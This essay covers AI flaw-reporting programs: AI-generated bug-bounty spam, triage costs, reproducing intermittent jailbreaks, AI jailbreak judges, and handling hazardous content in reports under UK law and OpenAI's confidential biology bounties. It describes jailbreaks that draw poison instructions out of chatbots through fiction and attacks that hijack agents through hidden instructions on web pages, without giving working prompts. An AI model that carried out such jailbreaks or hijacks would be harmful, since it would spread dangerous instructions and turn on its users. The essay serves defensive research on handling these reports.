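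On October 1, 2026, Google went further and stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its bounty for open-source software, which covers projects such as the programming language Go. It blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", as Markovic (2026) reported in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. Keverenge (2026) noted in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* that Google had already complained in March about invented bugs and trivial findings. Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. Until then, it directs researchers to its other bounties and to a program that pays for security improvements to its open-source projects.

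Google's complaint seems to contradict the recovery at curl. One possible reason is that Google was still paying for reports and curl was not. Another is that the two programs received similar reports but described them differently. Even in curl's good months, roughly 85% of reports did not turn out to be vulnerabilities, and a company that counted only confirmed vulnerabilities could fairly call the vast majority invalid. Google's announcement gave no figures, so it is hard to tell how many of its reports described made-up flaws and how many described real but harmless bugs.

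Other programs also stopped paying or closed. The file-sharing company Nextcloud suspended its rewards but still accepts reports that people have verified by hand and can support with screenshots, according to heise online's *Due to AI*. The Internet Bug Bounty, the fund that had paid curl's reporters, stopped taking submissions at the end of March.

### Does a broad scope make the flood worse?

All of these programs had a narrow scope. Curl's bounty paid only for vulnerabilities in one piece of software, and Google's covered flaws that substantially affect the confidentiality or integrity of users' data. These limits didn't keep out poor reports, because somebody has to read a report before rejecting it as out of scope, and a language model asked for a vulnerability will describe its finding as one.

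These cases suggest that poor reports have more to do with payment and how easy reports are to write than with a program's breadth. The evidence is indirect, since no comparable program with a broad scope was running at the same time. Payment also isn't a complete explanation. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, and found that their report numbers had stayed mostly flat or declined slightly while curl's rose sharply. Stenberg suspected that money was a large part of the cause but could not explain why curl was affected more than the others.

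Broader coverage would likely add to the problem. A false report about curl has to refer to code, but anyone can get an odd answer from a chatbot and copy it into a form, so c is close to zero even without AI. If almost any bad answer can count as a flaw, p rises too. Suppose a broad program offers the same $250 and accepts one careless report in ten instead of one in a hundred. Each submission is then worth $25 to the sender on average, instead of $2.50.

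The number of possible reporters is also much larger. If a chatbot has a billion users and one in a million sends a report each month, the developer gets 1,000 reports, around thirty times the number that strained curl's team in the spring. A large AI company can afford more staff than a volunteer project, but it would need a good way to sort the reports.

Many of these reports might be honest but add little. If hundreds of people each send a slightly reworded version of a known jailbreak, staff learn almost nothing new from most of them. A form such as FLARE-AI, which can send one report to many companies at once, could also put a poor report into many queues. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that people could abuse this feature if it lacks proper access controls.

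A program that covers all model behavior is most at risk of being flooded with poor reports when it also has a standing cash offer. Without the offer, a developer would still get careless complaints, but people would have little reason to produce them in bulk. However, an unpaid program could attract people who want credit or publicity.

### Ending payment, limiting reporters and charging them

Removing the reward is the simplest remedy, and curl has lost less by it than one might expect. Its paid program confirmed 87 vulnerabilities in nearly seven years. In 2026 the project had confirmed 81 by November, and it offered no reward for almost all of that time. Better AI tools account for much of this, and some of the most productive reporters were security companies with their own reasons to take part. Independent researchers who depend on bounties might well have gone elsewhere. In March,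 Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] March 13, 2026* remarked that no reporter had questioned the lack of a reward since the bounty ended.

For reports about model behavior, the loss would probably be smaller still. A patient who got a wrong drug dose or an academic who studies bias in hiring usually has a reason other than a bounty to report a problem. Developers could then save their money for narrow contests in difficult areas, such as OpenAI's private campaigns on biological safety.

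Reputation rules suit professional bug hunters better than the general public. A company can reserve its fastest queue for people whose earlier reports were good, but most people who notice a flaw in a chatbot will report only once. A nurse who finds a dangerous answer about insulin has no record of valid reports, and a program that required one would turn her away. It makes more sense to accept newcomers and restrict people who repeatedly send junk. Apple does this in addition to its cap. It may stop processing a person's reports for 180 days after repeated ineligible submissions, and it may permanently remove someone after more than two such pauses.

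Giving known researchers priority requires some way to recognize them, but FLARE-AI lets people report anonymously. Anonymity protects, for example, an employee who reports a flaw in their employer's hiring model. A developer could put anonymous reports in a slower queue, so that people could still submit them but spammers wouldn't get the same attention as known researchers.

Apple makes a useful exception for paused researchers who have strong evidence. It still processes their reports if they have captured a "target flag", a value in Apple's software that shows an attack succeeded. Some AI flaws allow a similar test. In a contest for universal jailbreaks, the developer sets the questions beforehand and can check whether a prompt gets the model to answer them all. A biased hiring score or a misleading medical answer has no such test, and people may disagree about whether the output is wrong.

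Deposits change the calculation directly. If the reporter pays a deposit d and loses it when the report proves invalid, submitting pays only when

p × R − (1 − p) × d > c

Suppose the program offering a $250 reward also requires a $5 deposit, which it keeps if the report is rejected. A careless reporter with a 1% chance of success can expect to gain $2.50 in rewards and lose $4.95 in deposits, so the report isn't worth sending even if writing it takes no effort. A careful reporter with a 50% chance still expects to gain $122.50. A small deposit can therefore deter bulk submissions while hardly affecting good researchers.

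Curl considered charging an entry fee and rejected the idea. Stenberg thought that international payments, refunds and complaints would create more work, and that a fee would put off some people with real findings. Laszka and colleagues raise a similar objection to an older proposal that testers should pay the cost of processing their reports. They suggest instead deducting money for invalid reports from a tester's bounties, which avoids an upfront payment. But this does little to deter someone who has earned nothing yet and can open a new account after each invalid report.

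A deposit makes no sense for a broad program that doesn't pay. Reporters could only lose money, and the people most likely to leave are those who were reporting as a favor.

### Grouping reports by meaning

Duplicate reports come partly from the reward system. *Proposal of a Novel Bug Bounty Implementation Using Gamification* (2020) links them to the custom of rewarding whoever reports a bug first, which encourages people to hurry. Apple reduces this pressure slightly by paying for the first complete report, even if a vaguer one arrived earlier. AI leads to more duplicates because many people use similar tools on the same code. Stenberg noticed that curl had begun receiving long, very detailed duplicates that people writing by hand would not have produced.

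Engineers can usually recognize duplicate reports of a software bug because they lead to the same faulty lines of code. Reports about a model's behavior don't lead to such lines, so a developer would have to group them by meaning. Software can do this by converting each report into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings, and grouping the reports whose lists are similar. Staff would then read a few reports from each group instead of all of them.

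Suppose 300 people report that a chatbot gives poison instructions when they ask for a scene in a play. The poisons and plots differ, but the technique is the same, so a good sorting system would show staff a single group of 300 reports. A bad one might sort them by poison and create forty groups, or put them together with a report about a different technique that mentions one of the same poisons. The second error is worse, because the new technique could go unread in a group that staff believe they have already dealt with. Checking some of the least typical reports in each group would reduce that risk, but it would use up some of the time that grouping saves.

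Grouping also keeps information that ordinary duplicate rules discard. Once a vendor has confirmed a software bug, another report of it usually adds little, but fifty independent reports of a model giving the same wrong dose suggest that the error is common and reaches real patients, which a single report cannot show. A developer should therefore count duplicates rather than delete them, and should count separate reporters where it can, since one person with a script could make a rare mistake look common.

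## What it costs to check a report about model behavior

Somebody would have to check each report even if every reporter were honest and no two reports overlapped. The curl team found this once the reports it received improved. Reports about a model's behavior can take longer to check than reports about code, because the model may answer the same prompt differently each time and people may disagree about whether an answer breaks a rule.

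### An hour to show that nothing is wrong

Some of the most useful figures on how much work it takes to check reports come from Microsoft. Joe Miller described the company's queue for vulnerability reports at Offensive AI Con, a security conference, in October 2026. *Needle problem?* (Ellis, 2026) relays the main numbers. Ellis had helped build the triage queues at Bugcrowd, which runs bounty programs for others. Submissions to Microsoft had risen tenfold to about 10,000 a month, and an engineer needed at least an hour to show that a reported problem did not exist. The share of reports with nothing to fix had peaked at 42% and since fallen to 24%.

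At the current rate, the empty reports alone take

10,000 × 0.24 × 1 hour = 2,400 hours a month

An engineer works about 160 hours a month, so this would occupy 15 people full time. Before the rise, Microsoft received about 1,000 reports a month. Even if 42% of those had been empty, three engineers could have ruled those out. Although the reports became better on average, the work of ruling out the empty ones grew more than fivefold. The figure of 15 people is a minimum, because it leaves out work on the 7,600 reports a month that did give Microsoft something to fix.

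The figures are second-hand. Microsoft's *Strengthening secure software at global scale* (2026), an official post from April, gives only a rough number, thousands of reports a year, which fits the level before the rise. The figures are also for software, and checking a report about a model may take more than an hour.

### From the inbox to someone who can act

Suppose a report arrives that a chatbot gives poison instructions when someone asks for them as dialogue in a play. The person doing triage has to find out which system produced the answer, reproduce it, decide whether it breaks a policy, check for earlier reports of the same problem, rate its severity, and find a team that can act on it. Software flaw reports go through the same steps, but nearly all of them are harder for reports about model behavior.

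*Identifying the system.* Someone who reports a bug in a photo viewer can read its version number, and the vendor can install that version. The name "Claude" or "ChatGPT" is much less precise. Claude, for example, comes in several model families and versions and has modes such as extended thinking. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that, besides the access route, they need the model's version and the person's location, because local laws may apply. The developer may also have changed the model or its filters since the reporter saw the answer.

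Rerunning a reported prompt may not reproduce the behavior, whereas an image file contains everything needed to trigger the photo viewer's bug. If the jailbreak took forty messages, the last one will do nothing by itself. If the chatbot had stored facts about the user, a fresh account may behave differently. To repeat an attack on an agent, staff also need the web page or email that carried the hidden instructions.

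*Judging the output.* The image file either runs hidden code or it doesn't, but the play is harder to judge. It might name a real poison without giving the quantity, or describe a method that wouldn't work. A security engineer probably can't tell, so the report has to wait for a chemist. A bias report needs a statistician. Suppose a researcher submits 30 pairs of job applications that are identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's, and the man scores higher in 18 pairs. If the model were fair and there were no ties, men would score higher in at least 18 pairs about 18% of the time. They would score higher in at least 180 of 300 pairs, the same proportion, only about once in 3,000 times.

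*Looking for duplicates.* Staff can't trace two jailbreaks to the same faulty line, so they have to compare them by meaning.

*Rating severity.* How serious the poison play is depends on how much it adds to what a search engine would find and on how often the trick works. For the hiring model, severity depends on how many employers use the scores and how heavily they rely on them, which the developer may not know.

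A report about model behavior may have no obvious owner. A report about the photo viewer can go to the team that owns its code, but one about the play might belong with the people who train the model, those who run the filters or those who write the policy. OpenAI warns researchers that it may move a report between its safety and security bounty teams, depending on scope and ownership. If another company built the hiring tool on top of the model, the best person to fix it may not work for the model's developer.

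### What to ask of the reporter

A vendor can shift some of this work to reporters by requiring more detailed reports. Since October 20, 2026, Microsoft (2026) has graded bounty reports as Complete or Not Complete, and complete ones may earn more. A complete report has clear steps, a reliable and minimal proof of concept, version details, the conditions an attacker needs, the impact and, as far as possible, the root cause. Microsoft wants its engineers to reproduce the problem with little or no further correspondence, and it grades the initial submission.

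Few reports about a hosted model could meet that standard. The researcher with the job applications can supply the data and the steps but usually not the root cause. The patient who got a wrong drug dose may have only a screenshot. A flaw that appears once in twenty tries is real, but a demonstration of it would not be "reliable" in the ordinary sense.

Longpre and colleagues surveyed AI reporting forms. The shortest, OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd, has 7 fields and requires 4 of them. The longest, from MITRE ATLAS, a project that catalogs attacks on AI systems, has 53 and requires 15. CISA's form has fewer fields than the MITRE ATLAS form but requires up to 20. More detail speeds up triage, but people are more likely to finish a shorter form.

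A form's length is also a poor guide to its usefulness. Most of the forms collected the model's name but had no standard field for the version or access route. Recipients also wanted to know whether the reporter had published the flaw or was about to, since this affects how quickly they must act. Only the forms from Google and the CERT Coordination Center collected this information.

FLARE-AI has few required fields, which keeps the burden low for casual reporters, but Longpre and colleagues concede that some recipients will still have to ask for more information. Recipients can't follow up with an anonymous reporter, so they may never be able to check a short anonymous report.

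When someone notices a flaw while using the chatbot, a report button could supply most of the missing detail by attaching the conversation, the model version and the settings, with the user's permission. The user would only have to explain what was wrong. The button wouldn't help the rejected job applicant, who never sees the hiring model, or someone using the model through another company's product.

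### Flaws that appear only some of the time

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one try and poison instructions on the next. If a flaw appears with probability p on each try, the chance of missing it in n independent tries is

(1 − p)^n

If a flaw appears in 5% of tries, someone who tries ten times has about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of missing it. Someone who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of seeing it. The reporter and the developer can therefore test the same prompt honestly and reach opposite conclusions.

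| How often the flaw appears | Chance of missing it in 10 tries | Tries needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 11% | 14 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |

Ten refusals in a row are weak evidence that a report is wrong, because with 95% confidence they rule out only flaws that appear in more than about 26% of tries. Five vendors in the study by Piao and colleagues gave unreliable reproduction as a reason for excluding AI problems, but a developer who closes a report after a few clean tries may not have tried enough times to see the flaw.

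*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how much refusals vary. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests to four small open models (7 to 12 billion parameters), running each request 20 times at different levels of randomness. An AI judge classified each response as a refusal, partial help or full help. Depending on the model, 18–28% of the requests received more than one verdict. For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, a single try matched the majority verdict of all 20 runs 92.5% of the time, and ten tries matched it 97.8% of the time.

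Those percentages measure the model's typical behavior, but a flaw report may concern its rare behavior. A request that gets a harmful answer in 2 of 20 runs is still refused in most runs, but an attacker can keep asking. Among the requests that ever got full help from a given model, the median expected number of tries needed to get it was two.

Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model always pick the most likely next word, doesn't entirely solve the problem. When Larsen did this, one model still gave five identical responses to only 17.6% of the requests, probably because of tiny rounding differences in the computer chips. In any case, a developer needs to know what happens at the settings customers use. The exact rates may not apply to larger models, which may be more consistent, or to jailbreaks, since Larsen tested plain requests.

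### OpenAI's 50% rule

OpenAI limits this problem in its Safety Bug Bounty by requiring that an attack that hijacks someone's agent work at least half the time. An attack that works half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, so staff can quickly dismiss a report if the attack fails every time.

Deciding whether an attack meets the threshold is harder. OpenAI's announcement of the program doesn't specify a number of tries. If staff ran each attack ten times and accepted it if it worked at least five times, an attack with a true success rate of exactly 50% would pass only 62% of the time. The next table compares ten tries with a hundred.

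| True success rate | Chance of passing with 10 tries | Chance of passing with 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 37% | 3% |
| 50% | 62% | 54% |
| 60% | 83% | 98% |

A hundred tries distinguish a rate of 40% from one of 60% well, but they can't settle whether a rate of about 50% meets the threshold. OpenAI would have to decide which error it prefers in those cases. It could, for example, pay unless the tests clearly show that the rate is below half.

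Reporters can also reach the threshold by luck. A researcher whose attack works 30% of the time has a 15% chance of getting at least five successes in one batch of ten tries. If she runs ten batches, she has about an 80% chance that at least one will pass. She may sincerely believe this batch shows what the attack can do. A program with such a rule should therefore ask for the results of every try, including failures.

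Requiring an attack to work at least half the time sensibly limits the work of checking reports, but that threshold is a poor measure of danger. If 10,000 agents read a page with an attacker's hidden instructions, an attack that works 5% of the time would hijack 500 of them. OpenAI could still accept reports of attacks below the threshold without paying a reward, or accept a lower rate from a reporter who sends a log of several hundred tries.

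### Missed problems and false alarms

Bugcrowd designed its queues on the principle that a real vulnerability should never be dismissed as a false alarm. Ellis still defends that principle. A false alarm takes an hour to check, whereas dismissing a real vulnerability leaves the bug in place, teaches the researcher that reporting is a waste of effort, and may discourage the next person who finds the bug from reporting it.

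The argument amounts to a simple comparison. A report is worth checking when

q × L > h

where q is the chance that it is real, L is the loss from missing it and h is the cost of checking. If an hour of an engineer's time costs $100 and one report in 20 is real, checking pays whenever a missed problem would cost more than $2,000. An attack that makes agents leak their users' email is far above that. So is a chatbot that reliably gives the wrong dose of insulin. A chatbot that once used a rude word is far below it.

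Ellis's principle therefore does not hold for individual reports of minor content failures. The other harms of missing a valid report are also smaller for these failures. A researcher with a working hijack may sell or publish it if the company ignores her, but a user who complained about a rude answer has little to sell.

Security teams already put off minor problems. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model was finding so many bugs in Microsoft's software that the company concentrated on the critical and important ones. It planned to get to the moderate ones eventually, and the internal documents that ProPublica obtained did not mention the low-severity ones, according to Techdirt's *Anthropic's New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026). Bug Bounty World's *The World of Bug Bounty June 3th* (2026) reported that one private bounty program has stopped paying for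 its lowest tier.

A high volume of reports weakens the principle, even for serious reports. Ellis acknowledges that giving every plausible report an hour of an expert's time worked only while plausible false reports were rare. Once the queue is full, an engineer who spends an hour on one report can't spend it on another, so h includes the loss of any real flaw the engineer might have found in that hour. An open-source maintainer who writes the newsletter Adventures in Nodeland reversed the principle after accepting too many bad reports, and would now rather push back too hard than let another false alarm through.

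Somebody has to recognize minor reports before a program can ignore them. A report labeled "Wrong answer about insulin" could describe a trivial slip in a history of the drug or a dangerous dose. A reader can usually tell which in a minute or two, though, and only the dangerous dose needs the longer check. A broad program can give every report the short look without promising to spend an hour on each.

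### Automatic reruns and AI judges

Developers can automate much of the checking. To test for a flaw that appears 5% of the time, they need 59 answers, which a script can collect in minutes. A person who spends a minute reading each answer needs about an hour, as long as Microsoft's engineers take to rule out a software bug. How much time automation saves therefore depends on whether another AI model can do the reading.

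*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated jailbreak judges with human labels. The harder of the two test sets had 330 responses in which the model did not refuse outright, and human labelers marked 73 of them as successful jailbreaks. The published rates imply that the best judge, JADES, missed about 6 of the 73 and wrongly flagged about 10 other responses. The JailbreakBench judge missed about 18 and wrongly flagged about 30. JADES splits the harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, while the JailbreakBench judge gives a single overall verdict.

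The judges also use different definitions of success. JailbreakRadar can count incomplete or fictional help, but JailMeter requires a reasonably complete answer. If the poison play leaves out the quantity, the two might score it differently even though both work as intended. To settle such cases, a developer has to decide what its own policy forbids and write that into the judge's instructions, because a better judge alone wouldn't resolve the difference.

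Automated judges are least reliable on the borderline cases that most need a decision. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), an AI grader judged each response five times. A person then labeled 618 responses, most of them chosen because the grader was inconsistent or abstained. When the five judgments split, the person agreed with the grader 56% of the time, no better than chance. Even when all five matched, they agreed only 79% of the time. The person found 494 successful attacks and the grader found 402, so a reporting program that relied on the grader alone would have dismissed many reports the person considered valid.

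Larsen's results suggest that the same reports also tend to be the hardest to reproduce. Refusals were by far the least consistent for requests for copyrighted text, where what counts as harm is debatable, and the most consistent for requests about self-harm. Some of the inconsistency came from the AI judge, which occasionally labeled identical responses differently.

Models that are allowed to discard reports can discard real ones. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), AI models searched software for bugs and then rechecked their own findings. They threw out 1,232 reports, of which later review judged 680 to be real. Many of these were duplicates of bugs the models had kept, but the models still lost 455 distinct real bugs and kept 3,979, so they discarded about one in ten.

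That may be an acceptable loss for minor content failures but not for hijacked agents. Letting AI rank reports for people to read is safer than letting it close them. If staff let it close some, they can check a random sample to estimate how many were real. Suppose the AI closes 5,000 reports, staff check 100 of them at random and three turn out to be real. The closed pile then probably contains around 150 real reports, and the developer can decide whether that is too many. Microsoft is taking a cautious approach with software, adding automation to check the quality and severity of vulnerabilities while keeping human developers involved.

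### Checking topics instead of single reports

Developers can also check a sample of minor reports instead of every one. Suppose a developer receives 1,000 minor reports in a month and staff read 100 at random. If eight describe a wrong drug dose, the full 1,000 probably include between 40 and 150 such reports. That estimate is precise enough to show that doses deserve attention, and staff have to read only a tenth of the reports to get it.

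Staff can then test the topic itself. They might ask the model for the doses of 500 common drugs, several times each, and compare the answers with a medical reference. They learn more from one such test than from trying to reproduce fifty screenshots, including how often the error occurs, which drugs it affects and whether the next version of the model is better. The amount of work then depends on the number of topics rather than the number of reports.

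Sampling works badly for rare and dangerous flaws. If only one of the 1,000 reports describes a way to make agents send out their users' files, staff who read 100 at random have a 90% chance of missing it. A person, or an AI model that errs on the side of passing reports on, therefore has to take a short look at every report first. Staff then check each potentially serious flaw individually, with as many reruns as the claimed success rate requires.

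Reporters would also have to accept a different kind of reply. The patient who reported a wrong dose might hear only that the report has been added to 80 others about medicines, and months later that the error rate has fallen. That may well be enough for a patient, but a researcher who has spent weeks on the hiring model will expect a verdict on the evidence. A developer that wants more such work will have to spend the hours needed to give one.

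## Dangerous information inside shared reports

The details that help a developer check a report can also help an attacker. To show a developer that its chatbot writes poison instructions into a play, a reporter should send the exact prompts, settings and answers. A stranger who obtains the report can read the instructions and reuse the prompts to ask for more. The report could leak from any organization that has a copy, so critics worry about channels that collect such reports from everybody and pass them on to many recipients.

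Most flaw reports carry little risk of spreading dangerous information. A screenshot of a wrong drug dose or several hundred job applications with biased scores would not help anyone cause harm, although the researcher should remove personal details from the applications. The worry mainly concerns reports of jailbreaks that yield dangerous instructions, attacks that hijack agents, and models that produce illegal images.

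### The method, the output and the news that a model failed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea of an information hazard in *Information Hazards* (2011). His types include data hazards, where specific details are dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen, and attention hazards, where the danger comes from drawing attention to something people could already have known.

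The prompts in the report about the poison play are a method for getting past the safeguards. They may work for other poisons too, but they lose much of their value once the developer trains the model to refuse them. The poison instructions in the model's output stay dangerous after the fix because the chemistry doesn't change. The report also creates an attention hazard by revealing that this model can fail, since an attacker who was trying several chatbots now knows which one to concentrate on.

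A reporter can often leave out the model's output, since the developer can reproduce it by running the prompts. If a flaw appears only once in many tries, though, the output may be the only evidence that it exists. The method is harder to leave out, because the developer needs it to reproduce the flaw and test a fix. Even a heavily edited report reveals that the model failed, but this is usually the least harmful information in it. Most attackers already assume that someone can jailbreak any chatbot, and they learn more from a report that identifies which safeguard failed.

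### Software norms and slow fixes

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, addresses the related question of whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. People in AI had borrowed their ideas about disclosure from computer security, where publishing a vulnerability often favors defenders because the vendor can patch it. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that the same can't be assumed for AI. The balance depends on whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, how well each side can use it, whether a good fix exists, and how easily the fix can spread to everyone who needs it.

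Nobody can verify that a fix for the poison play is complete, so published prompts may give attackers a useful starting point for years. But a fix can reach users more easily than one for the photo viewer. Users of the photo viewer have to install an update, and some never will, whereas a developer that runs its chatbot on its own servers can update it for everyone at once. This advantage disappears when people have downloaded the model, because the developer can't change the copies on their computers.

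Shevlane and Dafoe's argument is about publication, and it is much weaker against private reporting. A report to the developer reaches the party best able to reduce the danger, and the sender already has the dangerous information. If the developer refuses the report, the sender still has the prompts and may post them online out of frustration.

### How leak risk grows with each recipient

Suppose each recipient has a probability r of leaking a report, and one recipient's leak doesn't affect another's. The chance of at least one leak among n recipients is

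1 − (1 − r)^n

The table uses two invented values of r, one for careful recipients and one for less careful ones.

| Number of recipients | Each has a 0.5% chance of leaking | Each has a 2% chance of leaking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 2% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 10% |
| 10 | 5% | 18% |
| 30 | 14% | 45% |

The risk of a leak depends on how careful the recipients are as well as how many there are, so thirty careful recipients are safer than ten careless ones. The formula can also overstate the risk when several companies keep their reports on the same bounty platform. One break-in could expose all the copies, so each additional company on that platform adds less risk than the table suggests.

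A report is more likely to leak the longer it stays sensitive, just as it is when more organizations receive it. Suppose ten organizations hold a report and each has a 0.2% chance of leaking it in any month. If engineers fix the flaw after three months, the chance of a leak before then is about 6%. If they only make the flaw rarer and the report stays sensitive for two years, the chance is about 38%. Slow fixes therefore make sharing riskier even if every recipient is as careful as a software vendor.

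A reporting program has to weigh the risk of adding a recipient against what that recipient can do with the report. Suppose a leak would cause $10 million of harm and each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking. A second recipient then adds about $200,000 in expected harm. If that recipient is a competing developer with a 30% chance of having the same flaw, and fixing it there would prevent $2 million of harm, the expected benefit is $600,000, so sharing is clearly worthwhile. A public incident database can't fix anyone's model, though, and a summary that leaves out the prompts and the poison instructions could serve most of its purposes.

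This calculation supports sharing a dangerous report with other developers that may need it, but counts against sending the full version to everyone interested in AI flaws.

### Images that are illegal to hold

AI-made child sexual abuse material (CSAM) poses a more basic problem, because even the first copy may be illegal. In the UK it is a crime to create, possess or distribute CSAM, including AI-generated images, according to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. A researcher who tests whether an image model will produce CSAM may commit an offense if it does, and another by attaching the image to a report. The company that stores the attachment could also be at risk.

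Developers still need to hear about these failures. The factsheet cites 3,443 AI-generated videos identified in 2025 by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material from the internet. The stated increase implies that the charity found only about 13 the year before.

Longpre and colleagues call these strict-liability cases, meaning that good intentions may not protect the person who holds the evidence. Their table of 12 reporting systems lists guidance on the subject only for the AI Incident Database, although Google's bounty rules direct researchers to a separate route for reporting illegal content. Child-safety experts warned the team that a reporting form could accidentally spread illegal material. To prevent this, FLARE-AI opens with a question about CSAM, blocks reports involving it, and refers reporters to the authorities.

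The block depends on the reporter's answer. Someone who misjudges the apparent age of a person in an AI-generated image might answer no, attach the file and send it to a dozen organizations at once. Recipients still need a procedure for handling material sent by mistake.

Sending the reporter to the authorities also means the developer won't learn of the failure unless somebody tells it. The reporter could send the developer only the product, the account and the time of the failure, without the image. A developer that runs the model on its own servers may then be able to find the conversation in its records. Leaving out the prompts too would be safer, because the 2026 Act extends an existing offense of possessing "advice or guidance about abusing children sexually" to cover AI-made images, and written instructions for getting a model to produce them could arguably fall under it.

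Another part of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates an offense of possessing an AI model made or adapted to produce CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. That offense was not in force when the Act passed. A person who received such a model has a defense if nobody asked for it on their behalf and they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. A company that publicly invites reports of every kind of flaw might find it harder to show that it did not ask for the model. It could reduce this risk with a rule that reporters must never attach such models or images.

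### Authorized testing in the UK

After receiving a report, a developer has to check the flaw and test the fix, which could mean producing illegal images again. A Home Office minister explained in his *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that legal barriers and risks left companies unable to verify that their safeguards worked. Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records the same concern in the House of Lords, where the government proposed a defense for authorized testers.

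The UK government planned to let technology companies and child-safety charities test models before release, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. It also intended to bring together experts who would protect sensitive data, prevent illegal material from leaking from the tests and support the testers' wellbeing, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025).

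Section 111 of the Act, in force since June 29, 2026, lets the Secretary of State, the responsible government minister, make regulations that create defenses for people the minister authorizes. The section doesn't authorize anyone by itself. The power covers testing whether a technology was built or adapted to make prohibited material, or could be used to make it. It extends to extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The regulations may set conditions and fees for authorization and make it an offense to break the conditions. The government appears not to have made any regulations under the section by early December 2026, so companies that want to reproduce a report still can't rely on this defense.

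The scheme would be a strict form of tiered access, in which some people are allowed to see more dangerous information than others. It would suit a charity that plans its tests in advance, but it would not cover a member of the public who accidentally comes across an illegal image. A developer can't fill that gap with its own rules, because prosecutors could still charge a reporter whom the developer has promised not to sue.

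### OpenAI's confidential biology bounties

Developers have more choice in how they handle biological information, because it is often legal to hold even when it would be dangerous to publish. OpenAI invites selected people to look for jailbreaks related to biology and requires them to keep their findings confidential.

OpenAI announced its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) in July of that year, for a version of ChatGPT that acts on a user's behalf. Its *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) followed within weeks and invited people with experience in AI red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), security, or chemical and biological risk. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to find one prompt that got the model to answer all ten of OpenAI's biological and chemical safety questions, from a fresh chat and without triggering moderation. The first team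 to get all ten answered with several prompts would earn $10,000.

The April 2026 program for GPT-5.5 kept the same top reward, dropped the chemistry questions and covered the model only in OpenAI's desktop coding app. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the contest into an ongoing private program and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Applicants submit their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a nondisclosure agreement.

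In the GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 programs, that agreement covered all prompts, completions, findings and communications, so it restricted the jailbreak method, the model's output and the news that the model had failed. The fixed list of questions also gives some protection, because testers can show that a jailbreak works without thinking up new dangerous requests.

OpenAI's public announcement of the standing program still lists GPT-5.6 as the only model in scope after July 27, 2026. The company has released newer models since then, including GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It said it would tell its researchers about later changes in scope, so outsiders can't tell from the announcement whether the bounty covers the newest models.

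A closed program works well for organized searches but has no obvious way to handle accidental discoveries. Suppose a biology teacher preparing a lesson finds that a chatbot answers questions it should refuse. Vetting the teacher before accepting the report would not protect the dangerous information, because the teacher has already seen the answers. The developer should want to receive the report quickly, through a channel open to everyone, and then limit who can read it.

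### What secrecy costs

Confidentiality agreements can keep other developers from learning that their models have the same flaw. If a tester reports a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 to OpenAI, and it also works on models from three other companies, an agreement that covers all findings may prevent the tester from warning those companies. OpenAI could warn them itself, but developers seem to do this rarely, and Longpre and colleagues suspect that competition is part of the reason.

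Secrecy also makes a fix hard to check. If a tester finds a jailbreak and OpenAI trains the model to refuse it, outsiders who don't have the prompts can't test whether the fix works or whether a small change in wording gets around it. They may not even know that anyone found a jailbreak. OpenAI could publish how many people took part, how many found a universal jailbreak and how often the same prompts worked after the fix. These figures would help an attacker very little.

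These drawbacks last as long as the secrecy does, while the benefits of secrecy shrink over time. If attackers have a 5% chance each month of finding the jailbreak on their own, there is about a 46% chance that they will find it within a year. The published terms of the GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 bounties give no end date for confidentiality. For ordinary security vulnerabilities, by contrast, OpenAI's policy provides for agreeing on a disclosure date once OpenAI has a sufficient fix.

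A test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows that a developer can restrict dangerous information without hiding the whole result. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, received early access to the model on October 26, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). OpenAI supplied several versions, including one with its biological safeguards removed and one with only the separate biological filters switched off. The version with only the filters off rarely refused a set of requests about evading biological screening.

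SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on October 30. OpenAI then provided an updated version that refused every request in that test, and SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the model's public release. SecureBio published a summary on December 2. Readers could learn from it that one layer of protection had been weak, that OpenAI had changed it, and that an outside organization had repeated the test.

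This was a fairly easy case for disclosure. The versions with full production safeguards refused the requests throughout, so the summary didn't show attackers a known weakness in the released product. SecureBio was also working with OpenAI's permission, and a stranger who reports a jailbreak would not normally get access to unreleased versions. But developers could handle a serious outside report the same way, by asking a trusted organization to test the fix and publish the result without the prompts.

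### Cleaned reports, tiered access and delayed release

A cleaned report leaves out the dangerous details and keeps what its reader needs. For the poison play, a developer might divide the information like this:

| Recipient | Working prompts | Poison instructions | Model affected and success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the affected model | Yes | Only if it can't reproduce them | Yes |
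| Other developers | If a description isn't enough | No | Yes |
| Trusted tester who checks the fix | Yes | Only if the test requires them | Yes |
| Public | After the fix, if at all | No | After the fix |

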